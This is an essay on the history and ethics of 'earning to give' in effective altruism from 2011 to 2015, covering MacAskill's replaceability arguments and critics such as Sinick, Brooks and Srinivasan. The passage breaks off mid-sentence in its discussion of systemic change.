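# Earning to give in effective altruism, 2011 to 2015

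## How earning to give began

Earning to give means taking a higher-paid job than one otherwise would, in order to donate a large share of the income to effective charities. The usual contrast is with direct work, which means doing good through the job itself, for example in research, policy, a charity or a socially valuable company. Both terms come from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with their money and time. From 2011 the Oxford careers organisation 80,000 Hours and its co-founder, the philosopher William MacAskill, made earning to give their best-known idea. (MacAskill went by the name Will Crouch until about 2013.)

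80,000 Hours' current guide, *Earning to give*, adds that the job should be morally neutral or better, that the donor typically gives 20 to 50% of total salary, and that the donations should go to effective organisations that are short of money. The guide's main example is Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer in Boston who earned about $250,000 a year at Google and gave away half. 80,000 Hours puts a nonprofit chief executive's salary at $65,000, so Kaufman's donations would have paid for nearly two such salaries. In 2022 Kaufman left Google to help build a system to detect new pandemics in wastewater. He still donates, but much less, and now expects to do most of his good through the work itself.

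### Singer, GiveWell and the 10% pledge

The moral argument behind earning to give is much older than the careers advice. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer published "Famine, Affluence and Morality", written during the crisis in Bangladesh. Singer asks the reader to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Wading in would ruin an expensive pair of shoes, but nobody thinks the shoes matter. Singer argues that people in rich countries are in that position every day, because money they would hardly miss could save someone far away, and distance makes no moral difference.

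The principle has a strong version and a weaker one. Neri, in *Death in a Shallow Pond by David Edmonds*, quotes the strong version, that we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do it without sacrificing "anything of comparable moral importance". Taken literally, that could mean giving until another pound would hurt the giver as much as it helped anyone else. Under the weaker version, in The New Republic's *What Happened to Effective Altruism?*, people have to give up only what has no moral significance, which still includes many ordinary purchases, such as shoes.

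In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who worked in finance, founded GiveWell to work out where the money should go, a question Singer's pond argument leaves open. According to EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, they belonged to an informal group of colleagues who looked for the best charities to give to and found that good data often did not exist. Other members of the group then paid for the two to do the research full time. GiveWell compares charities by what they achieve with the money and recommends the best it can find. It weighs cost-effectiveness heavily but, as *Lessons of effective altruism* points out, also considers other things.

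Some charities can do far more good than others with the same money. In a later interview with the University of Oxford, MacAskill said Britain's National Health Service will spend £20,000 to £30,000 to give a patient an extra year of healthy life, and that the same money spent on insecticide-treated bednets does more than 100 times as much good. If that is roughly right, the choice of charity matters more than most differences in how much people give.

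Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, calculated that the Fred Hollows Foundation could cure one person of blindness for around £24. An academic who kept living like a student could therefore give about £1 million over a career, enough to cure about 42,000 people. Ord decided to give away everything he earned above £20,000 a year. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, who had already been persuaded by Peter Singer, made a similar promise after meeting Ord. On 14 November 2009, they and Ord's wife, Bernadette Young, launched Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. It started with 23 members. According to the EA Forum, 64 people had joined within a year and pledged $21 million between them.

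Ord's calculation treats the academic's salary as given. Earning to give starts from the thought that the salary is also a choice.

### Earlier versions

Others had already thought of earning money in order to give it away. 80,000 Hours lists John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, who told his followers to gain all they could, save all they could and give all they could. It also lists Friedrich Engels, who worked in textile management to support Karl Marx while Marx wrote *Das Kapital*.

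The philosopher Peter Unger came much closer to earning to give in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), in a passage Kaufman quotes in *History of "Earning to Give"* (2012). Unger imagines a senior law professor who could leave the university for a top corporate firm, earn far more, enjoy the work less, and give most of the money to save children's lives. He concludes that for many academic lawyers it is "seriously wrong not to exchange their present posts" for lucrative ones. He says much the same about economists and scientists, and thinks young philosophers should look for better-paid work too. Established philosophers might stay, since he considers them too old to learn anything profitable, but they would have to give up metaphysics for something more useful.

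While Unger wrote about what people owe, Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, treated earning to give as a question of strategy. In the summary of *Why Activists Should Consider Making Lots of Money* (2006), he observes that activists tend to equate nonprofit work with doing good and company work with selling out. He replies that a well-paid person's donations can pay for new nonprofit staff, whereas someone who takes a nonprofit job may partly be replacing another applicant. In the current version of the summary, last revised in 2019, he also warns that this approach does not suit everyone.

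In 2012, Kaufman looked for the oldest explicit statement of the idea and found nothing earlier than this essay until a reader sent him the Unger passage. Tomasik then told him that some of the credit belonged to Jack Norris, co-founder of the animal advocacy group Vegan Outreach, who had urged vegans in 2004 to see money as a source of power that could pay for leaflets. Earning to give therefore came partly from animal activism, separate from Singer's work on famine. Tomasik's writing also reached Oxford. In a podcast on its own history, 80,000 Hours lists his blog among the early inspirations, along with a talk by Ord that persuaded co-founder Benjamin Todd to take the 10% pledge.

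### From a lecture to an organisation

In early 2011 MacAskill and Todd were close to finishing at Oxford and unsure what to do with their careers. The standard advice for anyone who wanted to do good was to become a teacher, a doctor or a charity worker, and they found no one who had compared those jobs with the alternatives. They presented their first ideas to students in a lecture in February 2011. According to 80,000 Hours, several people in the audience decided to change their career plans completely, and several asked the speakers to start an organisation.

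80,000 Hours began as High Impact Careers, a project that volunteers ran in their spare time. The name 80,000 Hours refers to the length of a working life, based on 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years.

Sources give different dates for the founding of 80,000 Hours, mostly because they are dating different events. MacAskill (2014), in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*, counts the February 2011 lecture as a "soft launch". An EA Forum entry gives July 2011 without explaining what happened that month. The public launch under the new name came in November 2011. Sources that give 2012 probably date the founding from when the first employee started. The same forum entry says the group kept its first name for "a year or so", which looks too long. MacAskill was still writing to the "High Impact Careers" team on 13 October 2011, and by 22 November the name was 80,000 Hours.

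In that October email, MacAskill complained that the group's only word for a person who tries to live this way was "do-gooder", which, he wrote, "sucks". The group also needed a legal body that could employ people for both Giving What We Can and the careers project. On 5 December 2011 the two teams voted to name this body the Centre for Effective Altruism. They intended the name for paperwork, and MacAskill thought "effective altruism" was too abstract to catch on.

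### "Become a banker"

The careers project first got national attention by advising would-be altruists to become bankers, which was deliberately awkward advice. MacAskill made the case in a talk that autumn, and the group built a campaign on the comparison "Banker vs. Aid Worker". Britain was three years past the financial crisis, and Occupy protesters had been at St Paul's Cathedral, near London's financial district, since mid-October. The Mancunion's *Should students become bankers to end poverty* (2013) recalled that MacAskill's case "shocked many" and that the timing had seemed bizarre.

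80,000 Hours launched on 22 November 2011, the day the High Pay Commission published a report in which it attacked executive salaries. In its announcement, the group urged, "Become a banker. An ethical banker." It called this strategy "professional philanthropy", which it defined as deliberately pursuing a lucrative career to donate a substantial part of the earnings to the best causes. It suggested that a philanthropic banker's donations might help ten times as many people as an aid worker could.

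MacAskill made the case the same day in *Banking as an ethical career*, a post on the ethics blog of the University of Oxford's Uehiro Centre. He argued that a banker could earn "well over £6million" in a career and that half of that would pay for several charity workers. He added that someone else would have filled the charity job anyway, and that money can go to whichever cause is best. MacAskill wrote that over 40 people had found this convincing and had formed a community called 80,000 Hours, and that each of them could expect to save more than 10,000 lives.

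The last figure, 10,000 lives, is hard to believe, and MacAskill showed no working for it. Even a member who became a banker and gave half of £6 million, or £3 million, would have to save lives at £300 each. In the later Oxford interview, MacAskill put the cost of saving a child from malaria at £2,000, so the banker would save 1,500 lives. In 2013, The Mancunion calculated that a donor who gives £6 million would save 4,000. Either would be an extraordinary achievement, but neither is close to 10,000, and the claim covered every member, including those with no plans to go into finance.

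The same post names two other paths alongside professional philanthropy: careers with a lot of influence, and research into important but neglected questions. Few people seem to have noticed. *New website on careers for optimal philanthropy*, a notice on the rationality forum LessWrong, summed up the group's message as professional philanthropy and the idea that banking or business helps people more than aid work does. One reader, about to choose a degree, asked whether banking really was the best route. Four years later, *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* in the London Review of Books still introduced 80,000 Hours as the charity that had raised eyebrows by steering graduates into philanthropic banking. By then MacAskill had conceded that the heavy emphasis was "a marketing strategy", as quoted in the Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good*.

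Readers of the original post challenged the argument immediately. One wrote that he was a hit-man who earned ten times as much as a banker, would be replaced if he resigned, and could fund only the very best causes, and he asked to join. MacAskill answered with the doctrine of double effect, the principle that a person may cause harm as an unintended side-effect of pursuing a much greater good. He argued that a hit-man kills as the means of making money, whereas a banker, even if banking does serious harm, does not harm anyone as a means and would happily earn the same money without the damage. The reader objected that a drunk driver does not aim to hurt anyone either, and MacAskill replied that the drunk driver is not pursuing a greater good. This answers the hit-man objection, but it makes the case for the banker depend on the good far outweighing the harm. MacAskill was sure that it did,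 by a ratio better than five to one, but he gave no estimate of the harm.

Another reader objected that people are not interchangeable, and that he might be a much better aid worker than banker. A group member who signed himself Ben largely agreed. He made a much more modest claim than the slogan did, writing that the argument was about what is typically true, and that people with especially valuable skills, or with no talent for earning money, would do more good in a charity job.

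### The BBC interview

MacAskill also appeared that morning on *Today*, BBC Radio 4's breakfast news programme, with the presenter John Humphrys and Ian Hislop, editor of the satirical magazine *Private Eye*. Hislop's documentary on Victorian philanthropists, *When Bankers Were Good*, was due to air on BBC 2 that evening. The fullest account of the conversation is 80,000 Hours' *Today Show*, which mixes what the speakers said with the group's own rebuttals and so favours MacAskill's side.

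Humphrys asked whether, on this logic, everyone should become a banker and nobody a charity worker. MacAskill replied that the group was not that persuasive. He said that far more people wanted charity jobs than could get them, and that a few dozen people choosing other careers would not cause a shortage. Humphrys remarked that he knew plenty of people who wanted lucrative careers but not many who wanted to give the money away. MacAskill said the organisation's purpose was to change that.

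Young people might also lose their ideals as they got older and richer. To prevent this, the group planned to recruit students, who were used to living on little and had no expensive habits to give up, and to surround them with friends who had made the same commitment. In November 2011 the plan was untested, because the community was new and its members had hardly begun the careers in which they were supposed to stay generous.

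Hislop wondered whether it might be better to try to influence people who were already rich. Quaker and Jewish bankers of the Victorian period, who were outsiders in their society, had worried about the ethics of their trade and given a lot away, and he thought modern banking had lost that culture. MacAskill agreed and added a claim that is not in the blog post. He said bankers with ethical motives might also do the job better, avoiding the greed and short-termism that had helped cause the 2008 crash. He offered no evidence for this, and it is a different argument from the one about donations because it counts the banking itself as a way of doing good.

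### A better name

The term "professional philanthropy" lasted less than two years before "earning to give" replaced it. On 15 August 2012, Kaufman complained in *Professional Philanthropy* (2012) that the phrase made people picture someone already rich who gives money away as a full-time job. He had also long thought the group's abbreviation, "pro-phil", meant professional philosophy. He asked for a term that conveyed choosing a job for what one could donate. Tomasik suggested "Earning to Give" or "Earning to Donate" on a mailing list, and the list had settled on "Earning to Give" by 19 August. In an update of 26 February 2013, Kaufman noted that this now seemed to be the standard term. A few months later, newspapers on both sides of the Atlantic wrote about the idea.

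## MacAskill's argument for high-earning careers

MacAskill made the case for earning to give most carefully in a philosophy paper, *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), published online that June and in print in 2014. A shorter popular version, *To save the world, don't get a job at a charity* (2013), had come out in February on the business news site Quartz. The 2011 campaign had started with bankers, but the paper begins with people who earn good money in jobs that hardly anyone objects to and discusses jobs like banking only afterwards.

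MacAskill makes two claims. The safer one, the Weak Claim, is that "typically, it is ethically preferable" to donate from "a higher paid but morally innocuous career" than to work for a charity. The Strong Claim is that it is "often" preferable to donate from "a higher paid but morally controversial career" than from a lower paid but morally innocuous one. A career is morally controversial if there is typically a strong non-consequentialist reason against it, meaning a reason that does not depend on results, such as a duty to respect people's rights. A career is morally innocuous if there is no such reason, and MacAskill's examples include engineering, pharmacy, private medicine and flying planes.

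MacAskill calls one career "ethically preferable" to another if it does more good for other people. He leaves aside what anyone is obliged to do and what would make them happy. His paper is for people who already want to help and are choosing how, whereas Unger had told law professors in 1996 that staying in their posts was seriously wrong.

### The Graduate's Dilemma

In MacAskill's main example, Sophie has two job offers. She could work for a charity as a doctor in the developing world, earning an average of $50,000 a year. Or she could take a lucrative job, earn an expected average of $150,000 a year and give away two thirds. Either way she lives on $50,000, so the two options differ only in what she does for others.

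The pay gap is the simplest reason to take the lucrative job. Sophie's $100,000 would pay one doctor to replace her at the charity and a second to work alongside, so she would do twice as much good. This counts only salaries, and a charity also has to pay for medicines and offices. The $150,000 is an expected figure, an average raised by the few people who reach the top of a profession. In a footnote, MacAskill concedes that the gap between median earnings might be well under threefold.

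Sophie can also donate money to almost any cause, whereas as a doctor she can help only through a charity that hires her. MacAskill cites the Disease Control Priorities Project, a large comparison of health programmes in poor countries, in which the best programmes did 60 times as much good as the median one for the same money. The Quartz article compares the cost of training a guide dog and its owner, about $40,000, with that of curing someone of trachoma, an infection that destroys sight, which is less than $25.

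MacAskill also argues from uncertainty. Over a 30-year career, new evidence and new ethical arguments will probably change people's minds about which cause matters most. A donor can switch from poverty to green technology with one bank transfer, but an aid worker would have to retrain.

The last argument is replaceability, the degree to which someone else in the same job would have done the same good. Suppose Sophie would save ten lives a week at the charity. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turns this one down, someone nearly as good will take it and perhaps save nine. Her counterfactual impact, the difference she makes by taking the job, is one life a week. If she turned down the lucrative job, someone else would take that too, but would probably donate little of the pay, so nearly all of Sophie's donations are extra. In the Quartz article, MacAskill compares the charity worker to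 a bystander who knows CPR and pushes aside someone who is already giving it.

### Forty times the impact

MacAskill points out that these advantages multiply. As what he considers a conservative guess, a typical graduate could fund two charity workers, at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and half the benefit of her own charity job would have happened anyway. Count the benefit of that job as 1. By taking it, she adds only 0.5. By donating, she adds 2 × 10, or 20. The ratio is:

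2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40

The inputs are modest compared with those in MacAskill's own examples. With the 60-fold difference between health programmes and a replacement who saves nine lives out of ten, the same calculation gives 1,200. He does not quantify the uncertainty argument.

Jonah Sinick, a former research analyst at GiveWell, criticised the Quartz article in 2013, and 80,000 Hours republished his main points as *Why Earning to Give is often not the best option*. In a preface, the group wrote that it had never claimed earning to give was typically the best option, only that it was probably better than a typical nonprofit job. This fairly describes the Weak Claim, but it doesn't address what people who can get an atypical nonprofit job should do. Sinick's objections matter most for those people.

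Sinick noted that GiveWell had spent about five years looking for the best charities in global health. Its top choice, the Against Malaria Foundation, saved an infant's life for about $2,300, which is much less impressive than curing blindness for $25. A donor should therefore doubt that anything far better is easy to find. Sinick also invoked the optimizer's curse: when people pick the best of many uncertain estimates, they tend to pick one that is too high. Both points seriously weaken the thousandfold comparison in the Quartz article, but they weaken the paper's factor of ten much less.

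Later evidence suggests that MacAskill's figure of ten is high but possible. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) reviews all the data its author could find. In the health data that MacAskill used, $1,000 spent on the median programme saved 5 years of healthy life, against an average of 23 across all programmes and 250 for the top 2.5%. The best programmes were therefore about 50 times as good as the median but only 11 times as good as the average, which is what someone choosing at random should expect. After allowing for exaggerated estimates, the author estimated that the best measurable programmes were 3 to 10 times as good as the average. Using 3 instead of 10 reduces MacAskill's ratio from 40 to 12. The author also thought the spread would be 2 to 10 times wider if it included work whose results nobody can measure in advance.

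Another objection is that the two workers may be less capable than the donor. The Quartz article gives finance salaries of more than $500,000 "if you do well", but Sinick replied that only about 1% of Americans earn that much. Those who can are usually much more capable than the average nonprofit worker, and one of them might achieve more than the two or three people whose salaries the donations would cover. Sinick made an exception for people whose talent is specifically for finance. For others, the objection is stronger the more they could earn.

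Sinick also doubted that skilled charity workers are easy to replace. Some good projects, such as vaccination, may need only ordinary staff, but other donors have usually funded those already. The best remaining work therefore tends to need highly skilled and highly motivated people, and there are few of them. If one of them turns down a job, the charity may get someone much worse, or nobody, or someone equally good who has to leave other valuable work. Sinick admitted that, by the same reasoning, the best jobs might also be taken already. His intuition was that it was easier to find another donor than another worker, and he noted that 114 billionaires had promised to give away at least half their wealth.

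MacAskill and Todd later asked for an economic analysis of the same question, which 80,000 Hours published as *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014). When one more person looks for work in an industry, wages fall very slightly. Employers then create some jobs, and some other workers leave for different industries. If employers and workers respond equally strongly to the fall in wages, the newcomer adds half a job on average. The figure is perhaps 0.5 to 1 for charity work, because people who want that work are reluctant to leave it, and close to 1 at a specialised organisation such as GiveWell. These are informed guesses, because economists have hardly any measurements for single industries.

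MacAskill's 50% is therefore at the pessimistic end for charity work. But even if none of Sophie's work would have happened without her, the ratio would only fall from 40 to 20. The result depends much more on which charity she could join and how good she is compared with the people she would hire.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and neither MacAskill nor Sinick used them. If Sophie's charity is already among the best, so that her donations could not go anywhere better, and only 10% of her work would happen anyway, the ratio is 2 ÷ 0.9, or about 2.2. She should still take the lucrative job, but its advantage is far smaller than 40. If each person she could hire is also only a quarter as productive as she is, her two hires do half of what she would have done, the ratio falls to about 0.56, and direct work does more good. The two options break even when each hire is 45% as productive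 as Sophie. The Weak Claim therefore holds under quite large changes to the inputs for an ordinary post at an ordinary charity, but it can easily fail for an exceptional worker at an exceptional charity.

Sinick also responded to the uncertainty argument. Someone who trains as a surgeon to repair cleft palates in poor countries will see firsthand whether the work is as valuable as it looked. If it is not, the surgeon can start another organisation, or move to cataract surgery or medical research. A worker may find out sooner than a donor that a change is needed, although the donor can change course faster.

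### Todd's apology

Todd already doubted the simple version of replaceability in his 2012 thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* He argued that comparing a worker with one hypothetical replacement is not enough, because the replacement leaves another job, which a third person fills, and so on down a chain.

In July 2015, Todd publicly called replaceability "a relatively weak argument" for earning to give, in 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*. He still thought that people do less good in a job than they appear to, but he argued that nobody knows how much less, and that half of a large benefit is still a large benefit. He also noted that employers often say they struggle to hire, and that their first choice may be much better than their second.

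He kept four reasons he considered stronger. Some people are unusually good at earning money compared with anything else they could do. Donors can shift their money to whichever cause is most pressing, which Todd thought could easily make donations several times as valuable. There is good research on where to give. High-earning jobs also often build career capital, meaning the skills, contacts and credentials that make a person more useful later.

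Todd also apologised that 80,000 Hours had, in its early days, sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and that it had been slow to correct readers who took this too far. He worried that this had put some people off jobs at very effective organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself. Correcting the mistake leaves the 40-fold estimate mostly unchanged, since MacAskill had assumed 50%, not zero. It matters more for the Strong Claim, because MacAskill's defence of harmful jobs relies heavily on the idea that someone else would do the harm anyway.

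### Taking a harmful job

MacAskill first imagines that Sophie could earn the most as an engineer at a petrochemical company. Carbon dioxide harms everyone slightly, wherever it comes from, so only total emissions matter. If she refuses the job, another engineer will take it and total emissions will hardly change. If she accepts, she will emit no more than the other engineer would have, and perhaps less, because she cares about the climate. Her donations will then help some people, and nobody will be worse off. MacAskill thinks the world's poorest people would all ask her to accept if they understood the situation.

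He compares her to Jim, in a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim can save 19 captives by shooting a twentieth, whom the captors would otherwise kill too. Williams told the story to criticise utilitarianism, but even he thought Jim should probably shoot.

The comparison works only if Sophie adds nothing to the company's output, which is doubtful. MacAskill assumed that a charity's second choice would be slightly worse than Sophie at saving lives. By the same reasoning, the company's second choice would be slightly worse at producing petrochemicals. The number of jobs is also not always fixed. Kuhn points out in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that some firms hire everyone who is good enough. If a harmful firm hires this way, each recruit makes it larger. Kuhn's example is the trading firm Jane Street, a popular employer among people earning to give, though he does not think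 it does anything unethical.

Todd replied under Kuhn's post that 80,000 Hours had never told people their net impact in a harmful job was zero. He conceded more in his 2015 apology. The group's early defence of banking, *The replaceability effect*, did acknowledge that some harm remains and that nobody should take such a job without doing something good with it.

The other case in the paper is a trader who speculates on wheat, making its price less stable and so hurting poor people. Her trades would hurt different people from her replacement's, so some people would be worse off because of her. MacAskill returns to the doctrine of double effect, which he had used in 2011. Surgeons may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five, because the death is the means of saving them. But most people think it right to divert a runaway train from a track with five people on it to a track with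 one. The trader's case is similar to the train case if she does less damage than her replacement would. If she does as much damage or more, MacAskill compares her to a pilot who bombs a munitions factory to shorten a war, knowing that civilians nearby will die. The bombing can be justified only if the benefit is much larger than the harm, so saving 101 civilians would not justify the deaths of 100 others.

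MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the profits to save 1,200 Jews, and deliberately kept production inefficient. People admire Schindler, and MacAskill thinks they would still admire him if he had stayed when he could have escaped and saved far fewer people. Anyone who objects to harmful careers therefore has to explain why Schindler was right.

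A reasonable explanation is that Schindler faced an emergency, unlike a graduate with several job offers. MacAskill and Todd came close to saying this in 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, first published in 2017. They treat Schindler as an exception, and advise that taking a seriously harmful job for the greater good is a mistake "in the vast majority of cases". Such jobs can damage a person's character and the reputation of a whole movement, people tend to overestimate the good they will do, and there is often a harmless job that pays nearly as well. This position is far more restrictive than the "often" in the Strong Claim, though they still allow some harm as a side-effect if the benefits are perhaps two to five times as large.

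### Integrity

Some people would refuse a harmful job even if their taking it hurt nobody, because it would betray their principles. In another of Williams's examples, George opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job at a factory that makes them. If he refuses, someone keener will take the job and make more. Williams thought George had a strong reason to refuse anyway. MacAskill grants this but doubts that many graduates are like George. Many have no deep objection to finance or oil, and some are still working out what they believe. Others may be mistaken about what their beliefs require. He argues that a climate campaigner who hates oil companies because they damage the climate should be willing to work for one if donations from her salary do more to protect the climate than her work does to harm it.

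MacAskill's example is Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but stayed to support Marx. MacAskill sees more integrity in this than in refusing such work. That seems right about Engels, who was committed to a result, the success of communism. But the example does not show that the same holds for someone committed to taking no part in a harmful trade. Such a person is not mistaken about how to reach a goal, and would break the commitment by taking the job even if they funded good work elsewhere.

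MacAskill also briefly addresses practical worries, such as burning out or being corrupted by colleagues, and suggests that anyone unsure could try a lucrative job for a year or two.

### Hit-men and bankers

MacAskill's paper also mentions the hit-man who had asked to join 80,000 Hours in 2011. It classes his career as "reprehensible", along with those of concentration camp guards, drug dealers and child traffickers, and MacAskill refuses to defend any of them. He keeps his earlier reply that a hit-man intends the harm and a banker does not. He adds that a morally sensitive person could hardly bear such work, and that a philanthropic hit-man would persuade nobody else to give and might discredit the idea of earning to give.

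MacAskill spent little time on how much harm finance does, though that partly determines whether it is a defensible career. In *Doing Harm Through Law?* (2013), he applied his argument to lawyers who help drug companies block cheap generic medicines, and simply called it implausible that such a career could do more harm than good after large donations. But in a reply to MacAskill on Quartz, Brooke Allen, who had worked on Wall Street for three decades, wrote that everyone in mortgage securitisation, the business of bundling home loans for sale to investors, would have to give "more than they have ever made" to undo the harm they had caused.

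A post on the Uehiro Centre's blog took up Allen's point in July 2015, days after MacAskill had said that only a small proportion of people should earn to give. The author welcomed the change but was puzzled that MacAskill had not included harm among his reasons. A donor can easily estimate how many lives a donation saves, but the damage from a financial job is hard to trace and shared among thousands of people. Someone could therefore do more harm than good for years without noticing.

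The post contains no estimate of the harm, as one commenter complained. 80,000 Hours later estimated, roughly, that an average finance job does about $70,000 of damage a year, while a $50,000 donation to the Against Malaria Foundation produces about $4 million in benefits, more than 50 times as much. These figures are very uncertain, but they would have to be badly wrong for the harm to exceed the benefit. They apply only to an average job, however, and 80,000 Hours thought it plausible that many executives who oversaw reckless lending before the 2008 crisis did more harm than donating their entire income could have offset, which is close to what Allen said.

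The Uehiro Centre post also argued that replaceability, by itself, can justify any job. Many drug dealers probably tell themselves that someone else would do it. Pablo Escobar, the Colombian drug lord, built houses and schools, and in parts of Latin America dealers are more popular than bankers are in Britain or America, so reputation cannot distinguish dealing from banking. This is a good answer to MacAskill's worry about disgracing the movement. But the post deliberately discussed only MacAskill's arguments from consequences, and so left out his main argument, that the hit-man intends the harm.

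In the comments, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed instead that reprehensible careers are those that involve gross violations of people's rights, while a law-abiding banker at most contributes indirectly to harm that may be the fault of the system. The author replied that ten hit-men who each give a victim a dose of poison too small to kill alone have all done something terrible. She suggested that it matters whether people can foresee the harm. MacAskill's wheat trader does foresee it, and he thinks she may go ahead if the good she does is large enough.

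## The 2013 press coverage and the objections it drew

On 31 May 2013 the Washington Post published Dylan Matthews's *Join Wall Street. Save the world*, about people who took well-paid jobs in order to give the money away. Matthews's main example was Jason Trigg, a 25-year-old computer science graduate of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who wrote software for a high-frequency trading firm. Trigg gave to the Against Malaria Foundation, where a donation of about $2,500 was thought to save a life. An analyst at his firm could earn well over $100,000 a year, and half of $100,000 would save 20 people a year at that price. Trigg reasoned that he could never save as many on an academic's salary. (In 2015 MacAskill put the cost of a life at $3,400, according to the London Review of Books, which would reduce the 20 to about 15.)

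Trigg lived with three roommates, walked to work and said he wouldn't know how to spend a large amount of money. Kaufman and his wife, Julia Wise, were even more frugal. They told Matthews that they had lived on $10,000 in 2012, partly by moving in with Kaufman's family, and that they gave away at least 45% of their income. In 2010 they had spent $164.44 a month on groceries and allowed themselves $38 each a week for nonessentials. In 2011, 80,000 Hours had hoped that people used to living on little would keep doing so once they had money, as these donors had so far.

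Singer told Matthews that he considered earning to give one of the most ethical careers, even better than his own. He said that a few philosophers have a lot of influence, but most philosophy professors make little more difference than whoever would have had the job instead.

Matthews also reported that neither MacAskill nor Ord thought earning to give was necessarily best "for all or even most people". They believed that policy work, advocacy and scientific research could save many lives too, and MacAskill said he shouldn't work in finance himself because he could influence people. Many readers missed this. 80,000 Hours had over 10,000 visitors to its website in two weeks, helped by a TED talk of Singer's, and complained that people still thought it considered earning to give the best path for nearly everyone. (It later regretted how it had handled the press.)

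Ryan Cooper, writing in the Washington Monthly, admired Trigg but disliked what the reasoning implied about everyone else. He argued that if buying a beer after work deprives a child of a bednet, almost everyone is doing wrong. He also thought that many great achievements came from greed, curiosity or accident, and asked whether Einstein should have been an accountant. His complaint is fair against Singer's argument but less of a problem for MacAskill, who had set aside the question of obligation.

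### "More hedge fund, less malaria"

A few days after the article appeared, David Brooks used his New York Times column to urge caution on anyone tempted to follow Trigg's example. Brooks thought Trigg was morally serious and might well save many lives, but he worried about what the job would do to the person doing it.

Brooks had nothing against hedge funds, but he argued that people gradually become like what they do all day and like the people they do it with. Someone who cared about malaria but spent every working day on trading would come to care more about trading and less about malaria, and would lose the reason for taking the job. This is the column's most damaging objection to MacAskill's case because it concerns results. The case depends on donations that continue for decades, and a 25-year-old cannot promise to still want to give at 45.

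Brooks also worried that earning to give could weaken the donor's affections. He wrote that most people love a child they feed and hug more than a child they know only as a statistic. He argued that someone who takes a job they have no passion for in order to help faraway strangers may become better at calculating but less capable of affection and dependence, and end up looking at humanity like "a detached god".

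The objection Brooks considered most important was that someone who takes a job mainly to redistribute the pay turns himself into a tool or, in his phrase, "a fiscal policy". This would apply even if Trigg never missed a donation. Brooks argued that we care whether our friends are good as well as what they bring about. Since work shapes character, he thought people should look for a job that is useful and also makes them better. He advised anyone who cares most about dying children in Africa or Bangladesh to go there.

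### The replies

80,000 Hours agreed that corruption was a risk and cited better evidence for it than Brooks had, namely psychological research showing that people's social groups strongly influence their behaviour. But it said Brooks had not shown that the risk outweighed the benefits. Donors could reduce the risk by choosing a firm with other altruistic people, spending their free time with like-minded friends, and publicly announcing that they intended to give. The group admitted that it was still early, but said people who had recently started earning to give did not seem to be in danger.

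The group answered the claim that a life is an end in itself by saying that other people's lives are ends too. It argued that hundreds of people would die of malaria if Trigg quit and stopped donating, and asked whether cultivating "a deep soul" was worth that. Brooks never said how many lives he would trade for a deep soul. But Trigg would have to keep giving for years to save hundreds of people. At 20 lives a year, he would need ten years to save 200, and Brooks doubted that he would still be giving by then.

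Brooks's point about people treating themselves as means also applies less widely than he suggested. Trigg did not feel deprived, and plenty of people enjoy programming or trading. An aid worker who hates the job but stays out of duty is using himself as a means just as much. The objection seems right about people who take work they find worthless, whether at a bank or a charity. 80,000 Hours replied to the objection about affection that effective altruism begins with love for the people nearby and adds the judgement that distant lives count equally. Neither side had evidence on whether donors were becoming colder.

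MacAskill had discussed some of the same objections in his paper, which came out online that week. He described three ways the plan might go wrong. Donors might burn out, especially if the work disgusted them, as a slaughterhouse would disgust an animal rights activist. They might never get a lucrative job, since such jobs are competitive and some employers may want a ruthlessness that altruists lack. Or their colleagues might corrupt them, so that they stayed in the job and kept the money.

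MacAskill's remedy for burnout was to join a community of like-minded people, or to spend holidays visiting the projects one's donations had funded. Anyone who failed in finance could try private medicine or flying planes. To guard against corruption, donors could announce their plans so publicly that backing out would be embarrassing, or sign a deed that legally bound them to give. The deed is the better safeguard, because embarrassment only deters people who still care what their old friends think. He also suggested a trial of a year or two, which would quickly show whether someone hates the job or is bad at it. It would show much less about corruption, which is slow and would change the person judging the trial.

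MacAskill thought these risks did not undermine his main argument, because they showed only that some young people have weak wills, and because charity workers get disillusioned too. This reply is unconvincing in a paper about which career does more good, since a predictable weakness of will reduces donations just as a low salary does. He accepted that it changes how much a person should expect to give.

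He could have given the better answer that his estimate leaves a lot of room for people to stop giving. Suppose Sophie, the graduate in his main example, gives as planned for the first five years of a 40-year career and then stops. If her planned donations were equal each year, she makes an eighth of them, and her advantage over an ordinary charity job falls from 40 times to 5. If the best charities are only 3 times as good as the one she would have joined, it falls from 12 times to 1.5. But if the charity she would have joined was already among the best, the lucrative job was only about 2.2 times as good to begin with, and she must give for around 18 years to break even. Brooks's worry about changing commitments therefore matters most for people who could get jobs at the best charities.

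### The political objection

Critics on the left complained that earning to give leaves the system that makes people poor unchanged. In a 2012 debate in the Oxford Left Review, which Kaufman's *Debate between 80,000 hours and a socialist* (2012) paraphrases, the socialist Pete Mills argued that high earners' interests become "aligned with the interests of capital", so they cannot push for political change without endangering their careers. Reihan Salam, writing in the National Review in 2013, similarly linked Trigg's approach to the conservative view that private action generally matters more than politics. In 2015 Amia Srinivasan wrote in the London Review of Books that effective altruism takes the world as given and ignores the deep causes of misery, though she conceded that someone could earn to give for radical causes, as Engels did. 80,000 Hours had already made that point in its defence.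 In July 2015 its Robert Wiblin argued that a donor who pays a campaigner's salary is also working for systemic change, so earning to give is "simply neutral" on the question. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give is systemic change* went further, arguing that a world where almost everyone gave away 10% would itself be a different system, but it accepted that donations do not excuse a job that does a lot to prevent change, such as professional strikebreaking. In a response that mentions Srinivasan, Slate Star Codex's *Beware Systemic Change* pointed out that the minimum wage stays where it is because many people oppose raising it, not because of a lack of funding. If so, some political causes may have little use for 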